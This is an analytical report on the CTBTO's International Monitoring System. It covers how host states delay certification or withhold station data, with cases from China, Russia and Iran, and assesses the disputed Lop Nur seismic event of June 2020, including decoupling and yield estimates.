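A station counts as installed once its design, construction and equipment are complete and testing can begin. It then sends data to Vienna, where the secretariat compares its performance with the specifications for its type. If the station meets all of them, the Commission certifies it as an operational facility of the IMS, and its readings enter routine analysis. Gas-detection systems need a separate certificate, and the Commission had certified 26 of the 40 planned by the end of 2025. Laboratories also need a separate certificate for each kind of work. By then, 14 of the 16 laboratories were certified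 for particles, but only five were certified for gases.

The Commission formally decides whether to certify a station, but the secretariat cannot test it without data and access from the host. A government can keep a finished station in testing for years by sending data intermittently or repeatedly postponing the experts' visit. With a willing host, testing may take only months. The Peleduy station was already sending data when construction ended, and the CTBTO expected to certify it within two to three months.

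After certifying a primary seismic, infrasound, hydroacoustic or radionuclide station, the Commission usually signs a contract with the operator and helps pay to run it. A host can delay the contract by haggling over the price. To keep costs down, the secretariat has written standard operation and maintenance plans, which 141 stations had adopted by 2025.

Replacing worn-out equipment takes the host and the secretariat back through several of the earlier steps. The new parts must clear customs, technicians need access, and the secretariat has to revalidate the station, which means checking that it still meets the specifications after a major change. The Commission worked on 62 such projects in 2025 and completed 13. A government that cooperated fully in building a station can therefore delay the replacement of its equipment a decade later without withdrawing from any agreement.

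### Why auxiliary stations are more exposed

Auxiliary seismic stations get less support than the rest of the network. The host pays to operate, maintain and guard them. The Commission's regular budget covers only transmitting and authenticating their data, which in practice means an interface computer and items such as a backup power supply. The operating contracts do not cover auxiliary stations, so the host has to find the money to replace a failed sensor.

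The CTBTO reports that this is a serious problem for developing countries whose stations do not belong to a larger network with its own maintenance programme. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan pay for some repairs. In 2025 two Indonesian stations and one in Kazakhstan resumed operation, and the secretariat acted to stabilise others in Bangladesh, Senegal and Sri Lanka. Indonesia's agreement had taken effect that April, which may have helped its repairs.

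A reluctant government can let an auxiliary station fail by neglecting it. But a poor government may neglect its station for lack of money, so a dead station is by itself weak evidence of reluctance. Despite the funding gap, certified auxiliary stations delivered on average 84% of the data expected from them in 2024, close to the 88% for primary seismic stations.

### What the eight states have built

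In the second half of 2025 the Commission certified one more station, in China, bringing the certified total to 293. The only other station certified since mid-2023 was in Russia. The number of installed stations stayed at 301 over those six months. Of the 20 not yet installed, two were under construction, five were in contract negotiations and 13 had not been started.

The table counts laboratories as well as stations, and "installed" includes those already certified. The CTBTO does not publish all countries' figures in one up-to-date list, so the dates differ.

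| State | Assigned | Installed | Certified | Date of count | Facility agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38 | 37 | 37 | March 2019 | None listed |
| China | 12 | 10 | 6 | August 2026 | "To be concluded" |
| Egypt | 2 | 0 | 0 | March 2019 | None listed |
| Iran | 5 | 3 | 1 | March 2019 | None listed |
| Israel | 3 | 3 | 3 | March 2019 | In force since February 2014 |
| Russia | 32 | 32 | 32 | December 2023 | In force since December 2006 |
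| Pakistan (not a signatory) | 2 | 0 | 0 | March 2019 | None listed |
| India (not a signatory) | None by name | 0 | 0 | March 2019 | Not on the list of hosts |

Russia is the clearest case of a government treating its stations and its ratification separately. President Putin signed the law revoking ratification on 2 November 2023. WKZO, an American radio station, reported that Russia would stay in the network and that a senior defence official called its last station, on Sakhalin, proof of its commitment to non-proliferation. On 14 December, six weeks after the revocation, the news agency TASS carried the CTBTO's announcement that it had certified the station, which completed Russia's part of the network.

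Egypt, by contrast, has paid its 2026 dues. It also has a new national data centre, where African experts trained in inspection methods in February 2024, according to CTBTO's *OSI holds 26th Regional Introductory Course in Cairo* (2024). Yet in 2019 both its stations were still only planned. Work on one of them, an auxiliary station, had almost certainly not started by the end of 2025, since three auxiliary stations had still not been started, the same number as in 2019. Egypt has its own institute of astronomy and geophysics and could run a seismometer, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

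Iranian officials have objected in public. Reuters reported that one suggested a new CTBTO station across the border in Turkmenistan was there to spy on Iran. The news site Al-Monitor reported that three monitoring sites in Iran gave American policymakers a live view of the country's nuclear activities. An article in the Financial Tribune, an Iranian newspaper, responded by rejecting the idea that the CTBTO monitors those activities. Iran has three installed stations, but in 2019 the CTBTO listed only the primary seismic one as certified.

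### China's stations, 1996 to 2026

China signed the treaty on the day it opened and has eleven stations and a laboratory on the station list. Seventeen years later, its key stations were still not sending data to Vienna. Lassina Zerbo visited China in August 2013, days after becoming head of the secretariat, and Chinese station managers received technical training the following month. The data began to arrive on 1 January 2014, according to a CTBTO statement carried by Scoop (2014), a New Zealand news site. Zerbo urged "other countries with unresolved issues" over their stations to follow China, which suggests the obstacle was not purely technical.

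Certification took almost three more years. CTBTO's *First station certified in China* (2016) reported a ceremony on 16 December 2016 for the radionuclide station at Lanzhou, when five other Chinese stations were already sending data regularly. CTBTO's *2017* (2017) records that the Commission certified four more stations in 2017: the Guangzhou radionuclide station in September, the primary seismic stations at Hailar and Lanzhou in November, and the Beijing radionuclide station in December. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published an official statement in September 2017 celebrating the end of the country's "zero-certified-station" history.

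The Commission certified no more Chinese stations for nearly eight years. The infrasound station at Kunming was installed by March 2019 but not certified until the second half of 2025. Robert Floyd, Zerbo's successor, presented the certificate during a visit from 20 to 25 October, and also attended a ceremony at which China launched the certification of its auxiliary seismic stations in Xi'an and Shanghai. He met officials from the foreign and defence ministries, the China Earthquake Administration and local governments, according to Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025). The CTBTO reported that Zerbo, after the certifications of 2017, had likewise met the foreign minister and a general from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Diplomats, soldiers and seismologists all seem to be involved in the decision,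 and any of them could slow it down.

The CTBTO's *Country Profiles* still listed the Xi'an and Shanghai stations as installed but not certified in August 2026, ten months after the ceremony. The two other auxiliary stations, at Baijiatuan and Kunming, had the same status, and the CTBTO has announced no certification process for them. A second infrasound station, in Beijing, has been under construction since at least March 2019, and the laboratory is still only planned.

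China lets the secretariat maintain the stations that are already certified. In 2025 maintenance teams visited the radionuclide stations at Lanzhou and Guangzhou, and the secretariat made an urgent purchase for Guangzhou because the station had failed or was about to. Equipment was also being replaced at both primary seismic stations.

Beijing probably controls the pace and sometimes speeds up when it has a diplomatic reason to. The three years between the first data and the first certificate may have been mostly technical work, since training managers and bringing stations up to standard takes time. But five certificates in about twelve months, after none in twenty years, are hard to explain by engineering alone. The data transmissions of 2014 and the certification process of 2025 also each began around a visit by the head of the secretariat. This explanation is a guess about motive, because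 China has not published its reasons. Its foreign ministry said in 2025 that it had "steadily advanced" its preparations.

### The American comparison

The United States was much faster. According to the CTBTO, the station at Mina, Nevada, was one of the first three primary seismic stations that the Commission certified, along with one in Canada and one in Norway. It stands on the site of an older station that scientists had used to study events at the Nevada test site. By March 2019 only one of the 38 American facilities, an infrasound station, had no certificate. (The CTBTO's undated *Large voluntary contribution by the United States* gives 39 facilities and 36 certificates.) All 12 American auxiliary stations had certificates by then, while China's four still have none.

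Some of this difference reflects a head start, as at Mina, where the Commission could build on an existing site. The United States also pays for much of the work at its own stations. But neither country has a facility agreement, so having one cannot explain the difference in results. The payment lists for 2025, however, show that China paid in full and the United States did not.

### Telling slow progress from a political stop

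An unbuilt station is weak evidence of a government's intentions. About half of the 25 facilities that the CTBTO listed as planned in March 2019 were in states that had ratified the treaty, including Britain, France, Argentina and Brazil. The Central African Republic had two unbuilt stations despite having an agreement in force. Poverty, war, remoteness or a poor site could explain many of these cases.

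A station that is finished but not certified is better evidence of the host's intentions, because the expensive part is over. In March 2019 there were nine such stations: five in China, two in Iran and two in Saudi Arabia, which has not signed the treaty. By the end of 2025 eight remained, and the counts by station type match the 2019 list without Kunming's infrasound station. None of these stations was in a state that had ratified the treaty. Since comparable testing takes months, the host of a station that has been ready for seven years has probably decided to wait.

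How long a delay has lasted matters less if work is continuing. Visits by technicians, equipment clearing customs, test data arriving in Vienna and dates for the next step all suggest that the project is moving, though slowly. A host's intentions are harder to interpret when it keeps discussing the project but never sets a date for access, or when it finishes some stations and leaves similar ones untouched. The best check is to ask what the next step is and who has to take it. If the secretariat is waiting for a part or for money, the delay is technical or financial. If the money and equipment are in place and only the host's permission is missing, the government is causing the delay, whatever reason it gives.

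The launch ceremony suggests that China has already given permission for the Xi'an and Shanghai stations. Ten months without a certificate could still be an ordinary delay if the stations are now sending test data to Vienna regularly. But if they have sent nothing since the ceremony, the launch was mostly a diplomatic gesture.

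## Sending data: how to tell a technical fault from deliberate withholding

A certified station is only useful while its readings reach Vienna, and every type of station in the network loses some of its data. Most losses have ordinary causes, such as a power cut, a worn-out detector or a broken link. But the host operates the station, so it can also stop the transmission and then report a broken link. A government cannot tell a fault from deliberate withholding using the CTBTO's yearly performance figures. To judge a particular gap, it has to look at when the gap began, how many other stations stopped and what the host did afterwards.

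### What the yearly averages measure

Data availability is the share of the data expected from a station or network that reaches Vienna in usable form. The data expected depends on the type of station. For example, a primary seismic station is expected to send a continuous stream, while an auxiliary one is expected to send only the stretches requested. The treaty's Protocol, on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, requires the requested data to be "immediately available".

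The CTBTO's 2025 background document gives these averages for certified stations in 2024. The last column converts the missing share into days for an average station.

| Network | Data availability, 2024 | Equivalent days lost per station |
|---|---|---|
| Infrasound | 97.54% | 9 |
| Radionuclide, particles | 95.53% | 16 |
| Primary seismic | 87.82% | 45 |
| Radionuclide, gases | 87.32% | 46 |
| Hydroacoustic | 84.52% | 57 |
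| Auxiliary seismic | 84.14% | 58 |

A low average is weak evidence that hosts are withholding data. The network has only eleven hydroacoustic stations, so one failed station lowers their average by nine percentage points. Part of the 2024 loss probably came from a damaged undersea cable at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, which the CTBTO planned to repair in 2026.

A high average is equally weak evidence of good faith. A station that sends no data for three days and works perfectly for the other 362 has an availability of 99.2%. That is higher than any network's in the table, even if the host chose those three days to hide something. Ten days without data would still leave the station at 97.3%. According to *Xenon-133 Coverage of Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, the designers of the radionuclide network aimed for about a 90% chance of detecting a nuclear explosion within ten days. A host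 could therefore withhold data from a particle station for all ten days and still finish the year above the network's average.

Such a gap barely changes the average for a whole network. The Commission had certified 73 radionuclide stations by the end of 2025, so three days without data from one of them would lower the average by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The published averages are also not broken down by country, and they leave out stations that are finished but not certified, so a host that never lets its station pass the tests does not lower them.

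Some adjustments make the figures even less useful for judging hosts. In its report for 2025, the CTBTO gives the availability of its communications network as 96.6%, against a target of 99.5%. Leaving out sites with long power cuts or maintenance work raises the figure to 99.60%. This adjustment removes the kind of outage that a reluctant host could arrange, although it is a fair way to judge the contractor who runs the network, who cannot control the electricity at a remote station.

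### Five checks on a single gap

Technical faults are common enough that a station's failure to send data is not, by itself, grounds for suspicion. In 2025 the secretariat made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were about to fail. The countries concerned included Canada, Japan and New Zealand as well as China and Russia. *Successes in Improving Data Availability to RN Station with Long Term Issues* (Hamani, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2019) reported that some radionuclide stations had had data problems for years.

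The obvious first check is when the gap began. A gap that begins just before a station would have recorded something embarrassing is suspicious, but less so if that type of station often loses data. An average primary seismic station loses 12% of its data, so if it loses them in whole days, it has about a one in eight chance of being down on any given day. On the same assumption, the chance for a particle station is about one in 22. Coincidences are also easy to find in hindsight, because with about 300 stations some gap will always fall close to some event.

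The number of stations that stop together is usually more informative. Suppose a country has seven particle stations, each off the air on 4.47% of days, and that their faults are unrelated. At least two of them would be silent on about 13 days a year, which is no cause for alarm. Five or more would be silent together on about one day in 290,000, or once in nearly 800 years. The weak point is the assumption that the faults are unrelated. Eight signatories run their own subnetworks within the CTBTO's communications system, and several stations could go silent at once because of either a single failure there or a single instruction.

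The host should name a cause that someone can check, such as a failed part that the secretariat then replaces. An explanation that changes during the outage deserves less trust, especially if the host shifts from describing what went wrong to questioning whether it had to send data at all.

If only the communications link failed, the station may have kept recording and can send the missing data later, which the CTBTO calls backfilling. If the air sampler itself was off, there is no data to backfill. A host that backfills quickly has probably not hidden much, since the authentication built into the stations should reveal any tampering. But the host may still have delayed the data deliberately, because it can look at the readings before deciding whether to release them.

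The last check is whether other countries' stations make up for the missing data. This partly measures the harm, but it also bears on motive. A government gains little by withholding a seismic station's data if a dozen others will record the same shock, so a fault or a dispute over money becomes a more plausible explanation. It has much more to gain if the station was the only one in the path of a radioactive plume.

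### China, 2018 to 2019

The United States made its charge against China in a 2020 State Department report on arms control compliance. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026) quotes the passage, which lists "frequently blocking the flow of data" from China's stations among the reasons to doubt that China was observing its testing moratorium. The passage includes no dates, station names or number of interruptions.

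The secretariat gave a different account. Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, quotes a spokeswoman telling The Wall Street Journal that data from all of China's certified stations stopped in 2018, after testing and certification were complete. In August 2019 the secretariat and the Chinese operators finished negotiating contracts for running the stations, and all five resumed sending data.

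Going by these dates, the five stations (two primary seismic and three radionuclide) sent no data for at least seven months and perhaps as many as twenty. If they sent none for a full year and were counted in the network averages, they would have lowered each average by about four points.

Kimball, writing for the Arms Control Association's magazine, treats the interruption as part of the normal process of certifying stations. That seems too generous. Negotiating a contract after certification is normal, but Chinese stations had been sending data since January 2014, before any of them had such a contract, so the lack of one did not make transmission impossible. The secretariat may have covered the operators' costs some other way during testing, and the operators may have refused to continue unpaid. If so, they stopped deliberately, though for an understandable reason.

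The word "frequently" also doesn't fit the secretariat's account, which describes one long interruption with a known end. Without dates, an outsider can't tell whether the State Department had other, shorter gaps in mind or described a single gap loosely.

Most of the five checks point away from concealment. No particular event explains why the data stopped in 2018, and the gap ended ten months before June 2020, when the United States later alleged that an explosion took place. All five stations stopped, but a contract dispute would explain that just as well as an order to hide something would. According to CTBTO's *Four more IMS stations certified* (2017), data from the seismic stations at Hailar and Lanzhou reach Vienna through a separate subnetwork at the national data centre in Beijing, so someone there could stop both at once. The spokeswoman did not mention any backfilling.

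That leaves a long interruption that nobody has blamed on broken equipment. The most likely cause is a disagreement over money or terms. The secretariat, as the other party to the negotiations, could have caused some of the delay. Beijing did not explain the interruption when it responded to the American charge. On 16 April 2020, a foreign ministry spokesman who was asked about the report said that China had made an important contribution to the Commission's work and that the United States was the country threatening to resume testing.

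### Russia, August 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reported that analysts at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, an American graduate school, had concluded that Russia was testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Such an accident would not have broken the treaty, because it is not a nuclear test explosion. But stations downwind could collect particles from the missile's reactor, and foreign governments could learn something about its design from the isotopes.

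The two nearest radionuclide stations, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting on 10 August, according to Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast*. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August. Webb wrote that by then only two of Russia's seven radionuclide stations were still sending data. The fifth silent station was probably Peleduy. The secretariat first mentioned it on 20 August, when it announced that Peleduy and Bilibino were working again.

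The timing of the Russian outages looks suspicious. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the secretariat, had posted a simulation of the plume's likely path. According to the South China Morning Post's *Global network's nuclear sensors in Russia went offline*, Dubna and Kirov stopped transmitting just before any particles would have arrived in this simulation. The plume also reached Zalesovo, in southern Siberia. Bilibino is harder to explain because it lies in Russia's far east, outside the area of the simulation. It may have had an ordinary fault, or someone may have ordered more stations to stop transmitting than concealment required.

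The number of silent stations is the strongest evidence. Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the Middlebury Institute, calculated the odds that five stations would fail independently within days of each other. *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack 2019) reports that he found this "extraordinarily unlikely", and even less likely so soon after a nearby radiological accident. The rough calculation above, which assumes seven stations of average reliability, supports the same conclusion.

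Neither calculation rules out a shared fault, which is what Russian officials claimed when they told the secretariat of "communication and network issues". But a single broken link should have cut off the affected stations at the same time. Dubna and Kirov stopped transmitting three days before Bilibino and Zalesovo, and two other stations kept transmitting throughout. A network problem could have spread in stages, but Russia never published details that would support this.

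The explanation changed on 20 August, when the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending data from national stations was "entirely voluntary for any country" and that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) compared the two explanations and noted that the stations normally send their data automatically. Ryabkov had a fair point that a missile accident was outside the CTBTO's remit, but a government with a broken network has little need to defend a right to withhold data. The president's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told reporters the same day that he did not know whom the stations reported to. The South China Morning Post reported that the defence ministry oversaw them.

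Peleduy and Bilibino backfilled their data. Zerbo thanked the Russian operators for "excellent cooperation" in a message that RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuel Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast* (2019) quotes in full. He added that they had cooperated under the network's provisional status, wording that was compatible with Moscow's legal position. The secretariat did not comment that day on Dubna or Kirov, whose readings mattered most. Bilibino was far from the plume, so Russia would have revealed nothing by backfilling its data.

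Other countries could make up for only a little of the loss. Norwegian monitors detected a small rise in radioactive iodine, RFE/RL reported, but did not link it to the explosion. Russia's weather service later named four isotopes it had measured in Severodvinsk on the day of the explosion. Pollack took these to confirm that the accident involved nuclear fission, but wrote that they revealed little else. The missing samples did not keep the nuclear accident secret, but if the aim was to hide the reactor's design, they may have been worth the criticism.

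Deliberate withholding is therefore the best explanation, at least for Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo, though no one outside Russia has proved it. Anne Pellegrino, one of the Middlebury analysts, also assumed that Russia did not want others to have the data, according to DW.

Russia had ratified the treaty in 2000 and did not revoke its ratification until 2023, so ratification had not guaranteed that it would send data. Ryabkov was partly right, because the treaty's own duty to send data had not yet taken effect. But Russia also had a facility agreement in force. If that agreement contains the usual commitment to transmit, sending the data was not voluntary for Russia. The secretariat did not press the point in public. It had no penalty to impose, and it needed the same operators to turn the stations back on.

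### Iran's intermittent and disputed record

In March 2019 the CTBTO listed three stations in Iran as installed but only one as certified, the primary seismic station near the village of Charan, 45 km northwest of Tehran. An Iranian institute for earthquake engineering built it under contract to the secretariat, according to CTBTO's *Six more IMS stations certified*. Certification requires reliable data, so this station must have worked for a time. The Financial Tribune, relaying a report by Al-Monitor, listed a certified seismic station in Tehran and two more in Kerman and Shushtar, but this higher count may include stations that were installed and not certified.

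It is less clear how long Iran's data kept arriving. In an AFP report in The Irish Times, *Iran denies breach of ban on nuclear testing*, a CTBTO spokeswoman said that the station in Iran had begun work in December 2001 and stopped transmitting at the end of January, most likely in 2002. Iran's ambassador in Vienna called this "erroneous" and said that Iran had always supplied data. The CTBTO's secretariat was better placed than the ambassador to know whether it was receiving data.

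By about 2018 Iran's position had reversed. The Financial Tribune reported that a foreign ministry spokesman said the CTBTO had no "active center or monitoring equipment" in the country and that no information was going to Vienna. His legal reason was that Iran had signed the treaty but not ratified it. This is a poor explanation, because the United States and China had not ratified it either, and both hosted working stations. It is also hard to reconcile with the ambassador's earlier claim, because if signing without ratifying ruled out sending data, Iran should not have been supplying any.

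American export controls, which restrict the export to Iran of goods with possible military uses, are another possible cause. According to the Al-Monitor report that the newspaper relayed, the State Department had signed a waiver allowing a Maryland company, Hughes Network Systems, to export satellite dishes and other communications equipment for the Iranian stations. Before the waiver, Iran might have had trouble sending data over the CTBTO's standard equipment even if it had wanted to. But the spokesman did not blame missing equipment, and he rejected the whole report as baseless.

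The five checks are of limited use in a case like this. There is no suspicious event to compare with the start of the gap in data. It is also unclear whether several stations stopped sending at the same time, because the CTBTO's spokeswoman spoke of one station and the foreign ministry of the whole country, and neither gave dates for individual stations. The main evidence is Iran's own explanations. Iran first denied that there was a gap and later said it was a matter of principle, so by its own account the gap around 2018 was a policy. It is still not known why transmission stopped in January 2002.

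### Who can see that a station is silent

Members can use the network's data even if their own stations are sending nothing. A host that stops sending data can therefore keep using everyone else's, and the Commission has no ready way to respond to deliberate withholding by cutting off that host's access.

Many members make little use of their access. A government normally needs a national data centre to receive and analyse the data, and since 2022 the secretariat has helped 17 states set up or revive one. Another 22 states receive data for tsunami warnings under separate agreements. Scientists, but not the general public, can apply for free access to particular data under research contracts. At the end of 2025 the CTBTO had 28 such contracts, with 60 users in 13 countries.

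A well-equipped government can see each missing hour of data for itself, but journalists and researchers depend on someone telling them. The Russian gap became news within days because the secretariat discussed it openly, and Russia then accused the CTBTO of meddling by sharing information with the public. The secretariat's account of the Chinese gap reached Kimball's readers in May 2020, nine months after the gap had ended. Other gaps may never have been made public.

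A US law could have filled part of this gap. Section 2595d of Title 22 of the US Code (official text in govinfo's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*) became law in December 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. It requires the Secretary of State to send a report on the network's sensors to the foreign affairs and armed services committees of both chambers of Congress. The first report was due within 90 days and the rest by 1 September of each later year.

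Each report must give the number of incidents in which sensors were disabled, turned off or experienced "technical difficulties". The quotation marks are in the law, which suggests that the drafters doubted that excuse. For every incident, the Secretary must state where the sensor is, how long the outage lasted and whether there is "reason to believe" that the host caused it deliberately. "Reason to believe" is a fairly low standard, well short of proof. The law covers stations in every country, including the United States.

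Five reports should have reached Congress by September 2026, but the State Department does not appear to have published any of them, and the law does not require it to. The department does publish a separate yearly report on other countries' compliance with arms control agreements. *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) states that some findings appear only in secret annexes, and the department could put its judgements about sensors there too.

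Published editions would be valuable even without the intelligence behind them, because others could use a list of places and durations to apply the checks on timing and simultaneous failures themselves. The total number of incidents would be much less useful. The secretariat and the operators carried out maintenance or technical support at more than 130 stations in 2025, so even an ordinary year should produce many outages. The law also does not require the report to include whether the host gave an explanation or later sent the missing data, though both would be useful.

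### What other countries' stations can replace

Seismic waves from a sizeable shock travel through the Earth in every direction, so no single host controls the record. When two earthquakes of magnitude 4.0 and 4.2 shook Iran on 5 October 2024, the secretariat analysed data from more than 25 stations (CTBTO, 2024). Losing one Iranian station would have made little difference. The secretariat took the same view two decades earlier, when the station near Tehran stopped sending data, and pointed out that stations in neighbouring countries could detect a test. In 2015, Zerbo said that the network could detect a nuclear test by Iran or any other country (Los Angeles Times, *UN official urges Iran to sign nuclear test ban treaty*, 2015).

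Stations abroad may not make up for the missing data if an explosion is small. In February 2026, Robert Floyd, Zerbo's successor, put the network's detection threshold at roughly 500 tonnes of TNT. Below that, a weak signal may fade before it reaches stations abroad, and a nearby station is more likely to record it clearly. Nearby stations also help analysts estimate an event's depth, which can help distinguish an earthquake from an explosion because many earthquakes begin far deeper than anyone can drill. A host that silences its own seismic stations therefore withholds little information about a large explosion but possibly a good deal about a small one.

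Radioactive particles and gases travel only with the wind, so if a plume stays over the host's territory for several days, stations abroad may detect nothing until the material has thinned and the short-lived isotopes have decayed. A large country with several radionuclide stations, such as Russia or China, can therefore withhold evidence that no neighbour can replace.

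## Judging a disputed explosion without inspections: Lop Nur, June 2020

On 22 June 2020, a seismic station in Kazakhstan recorded a faint signal from the region of Lop Nur, in western China, where China tested nuclear weapons until 1996. More than five years later, the United States said the signal came from a secret nuclear explosion, which China denied. The CTBTO's secretariat, which had the same recording, said the signal was too weak to explain with confidence. The dispute remains unsettled, and no state can demand the inspection that might settle it.

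### The charge and the replies

In remarks quoted by The War Zone, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026 that China had conducted a "yield-producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020. He said that China had used decoupling, a way of muffling a blast, to hide its activities, and that it was preparing tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons". He gave no yield for the June 2020 event.

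According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China "probably" carried out weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018. Its April 2025 compliance report did not mention a Chinese test.

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said on 17 February that PS23, a primary seismic station in the IMS, had measured an event of magnitude 2.75 about 720 km away. ThePrint's *'Not consistent with earthquake'* (2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but "a singular explosion". He ruled out an earthquake and said the data did not fit a mining blast, in which miners usually fire many charges in quick succession. IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese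 Underground Nuclear Blast* quotes a more cautious phrase, "a probable explosion". Jewish World Review reported that he also said the yield remained unclear because China had tried to conceal the test.

On the day of DiNanno's speech, Robert Floyd, the head of the secretariat, said in a CTBTO statement (2026) that the network had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion, and that more detailed analysis had not changed that finding. In a second CTBTO statement (2026), on 17 February, he reported two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC. He gave their approximate positions and said that these data alone were not enough to assess their cause with confidence.

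Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the secretariat mentioned the two events only in its second statement. The most likely reason is that they were missing from its bulletin. The seismologist Ivan Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, found only one event in the IDC's reviewed bulletin for the region between 21 and 24 June, a much stronger one 80 minutes after these two. Analysts probably had no reason to look closely at 09:18 until the United States named the time.

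The two statements are therefore compatible, but the first was a weaker assurance than China claimed. In *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Ambassador Li Song says the first statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation is groundless. The statement showed only that the network had not identified a test, and the network could have missed a small or muffled one. After Yeaw published the details, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington again called the claims "completely unfounded", according to Thairath, and described them as an excuse for American testing.

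### What the 500-tonne threshold means

According to Floyd, the network can identify an event as consistent with a nuclear test if it is equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or larger, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Individual instruments can record much smaller shocks, as PS23 did.

Analysts can detect a seismic event without being able to tell what caused it. They need several stations in different directions to locate it well. To tell an explosion from an earthquake, they also compare two kinds of seismic wave. An explosion pushes outwards on the surrounding rock and produces mostly compressional waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slips along a fault, usually produces stronger shear waves. In a very weak signal, the shear waves may be hard to separate from background noise, which makes the comparison difficult.

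The threshold varies from place to place. Kitov counted more than 5,000 events in the IDC's bulletin since 2003 for a wide area around Lop Nur, and estimated that the list is complete only down to about magnitude 4.0. Below that, the IDC's routine methods miss many events. Analysts can detect smaller events at an old test site by searching for signals that resemble recordings of past events there. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which says that this method may reveal underground explosions of a few tonnes or less. But detecting an event that small would not establish whether it was nuclear.

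Seismologists could much more easily judge a larger event near the same site without access to it. On 27 February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 shock occurred close to Lop Nur. Each whole step in magnitude means ground motion ten times as strong, so the shock's ground motion was about a hundred times as strong as that of the disputed event. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, compared recordings of the shock from central Asia with those of earlier earthquakes and Chinese nuclear tests, and found that it resembled the earthquakes more.

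### How a cavity muffles a blast

In an ordinary underground test, the explosion melts and crushes the rock closely surrounding the device and sends out a strong seismic wave. Decoupling means setting off the device in the middle of a large empty chamber. The hot gas expands before it reaches the walls, so it puts less pressure on them. If the chamber is large enough, the rock flexes instead of breaking, and much less of the energy becomes seismic waves. As Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control researcher, told NPR (2026), much of the energy never passes into the rock.

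How well this works depends on the shape of the chamber and the surrounding material. According to a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, cited by Liang, the best result on record reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70, in a salt dome. The study's estimate for hard rock was a factor of 20 to 40. A spherical chamber works best. Kitov cites chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities, where the reduction was only by a factor of about 5 to 10.

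The hard-rock factor is the better guide for Lop Nur, unless China has dug somewhere new. According to Liang, China carried out its past tests there in granite and other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, argue that the site suits decoupling because it is built into a salt lake, but salt on a lake bed is not the same as a thick salt dome deep underground.

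The method is hard to keep secret. Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kilotonne explosion would take a cavity about 20 metres in radius. If the required volume grows in proportion to the yield, 200 tonnes would need a radius of about 12 metres, which means removing some 6,700 cubic metres of rock without attracting attention. Radioactive vapour can also escape through cracks in hard rock, so it may reveal a blast that seismometers barely detect. A thick salt layer would contain the vapour better. Osugi points out that no one has announced finding radioactive traces from June 2020.

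### From magnitude 2.75 to a yield

For explosions packed tightly in hard rock, seismologists often use a formula that they fitted to Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotonnes)

For a magnitude of 2.75, the logarithm of the yield is (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75, or about −2.27. That gives a yield of 0.0054 kilotonnes, or a little over 5 tonnes of TNT. The same formula gives a magnitude of 4.2 for a 500-tonne explosion, close to the level at which Kitov found the regional bulletin to be complete.

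The estimate is rough because an error of 0.3 in the magnitude would change it by a factor of 2.5. The formula is also based mostly on tests of a kilotonne or more, so applying it to a few tonnes means extrapolating well beyond the data. According to Osugi, the Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR gave a range of 3 to 15 tonnes. If the explosion took place in a cavity, the actual yield would be the apparent yield multiplied by the decoupling factor.

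| Setting | Decoupling factor | Actual yield, starting from 5.4 tonnes | Actual yield, starting from NORSAR's 3 to 15 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed in hard rock, no cavity | 1 | About 5 tonnes | 3 to 15 tonnes |
| Long, tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 | 27 to 54 tonnes | 15 to 150 tonnes |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 110 to 220 tonnes | 60 to 600 tonnes |
| Large cavity in salt, best case on record | 70 | About 380 tonnes | 210 to 1,050 tonnes |

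The same recording therefore fits a yield anywhere from a few tonnes to about a kilotonne, mostly because it is not known whether there was a cavity. The difference matters militarily because, in the National Academies' assessment, tests below 100 tonnes are useful for checking safety and developing simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tonnes and a kilotonne can help improve more advanced designs.

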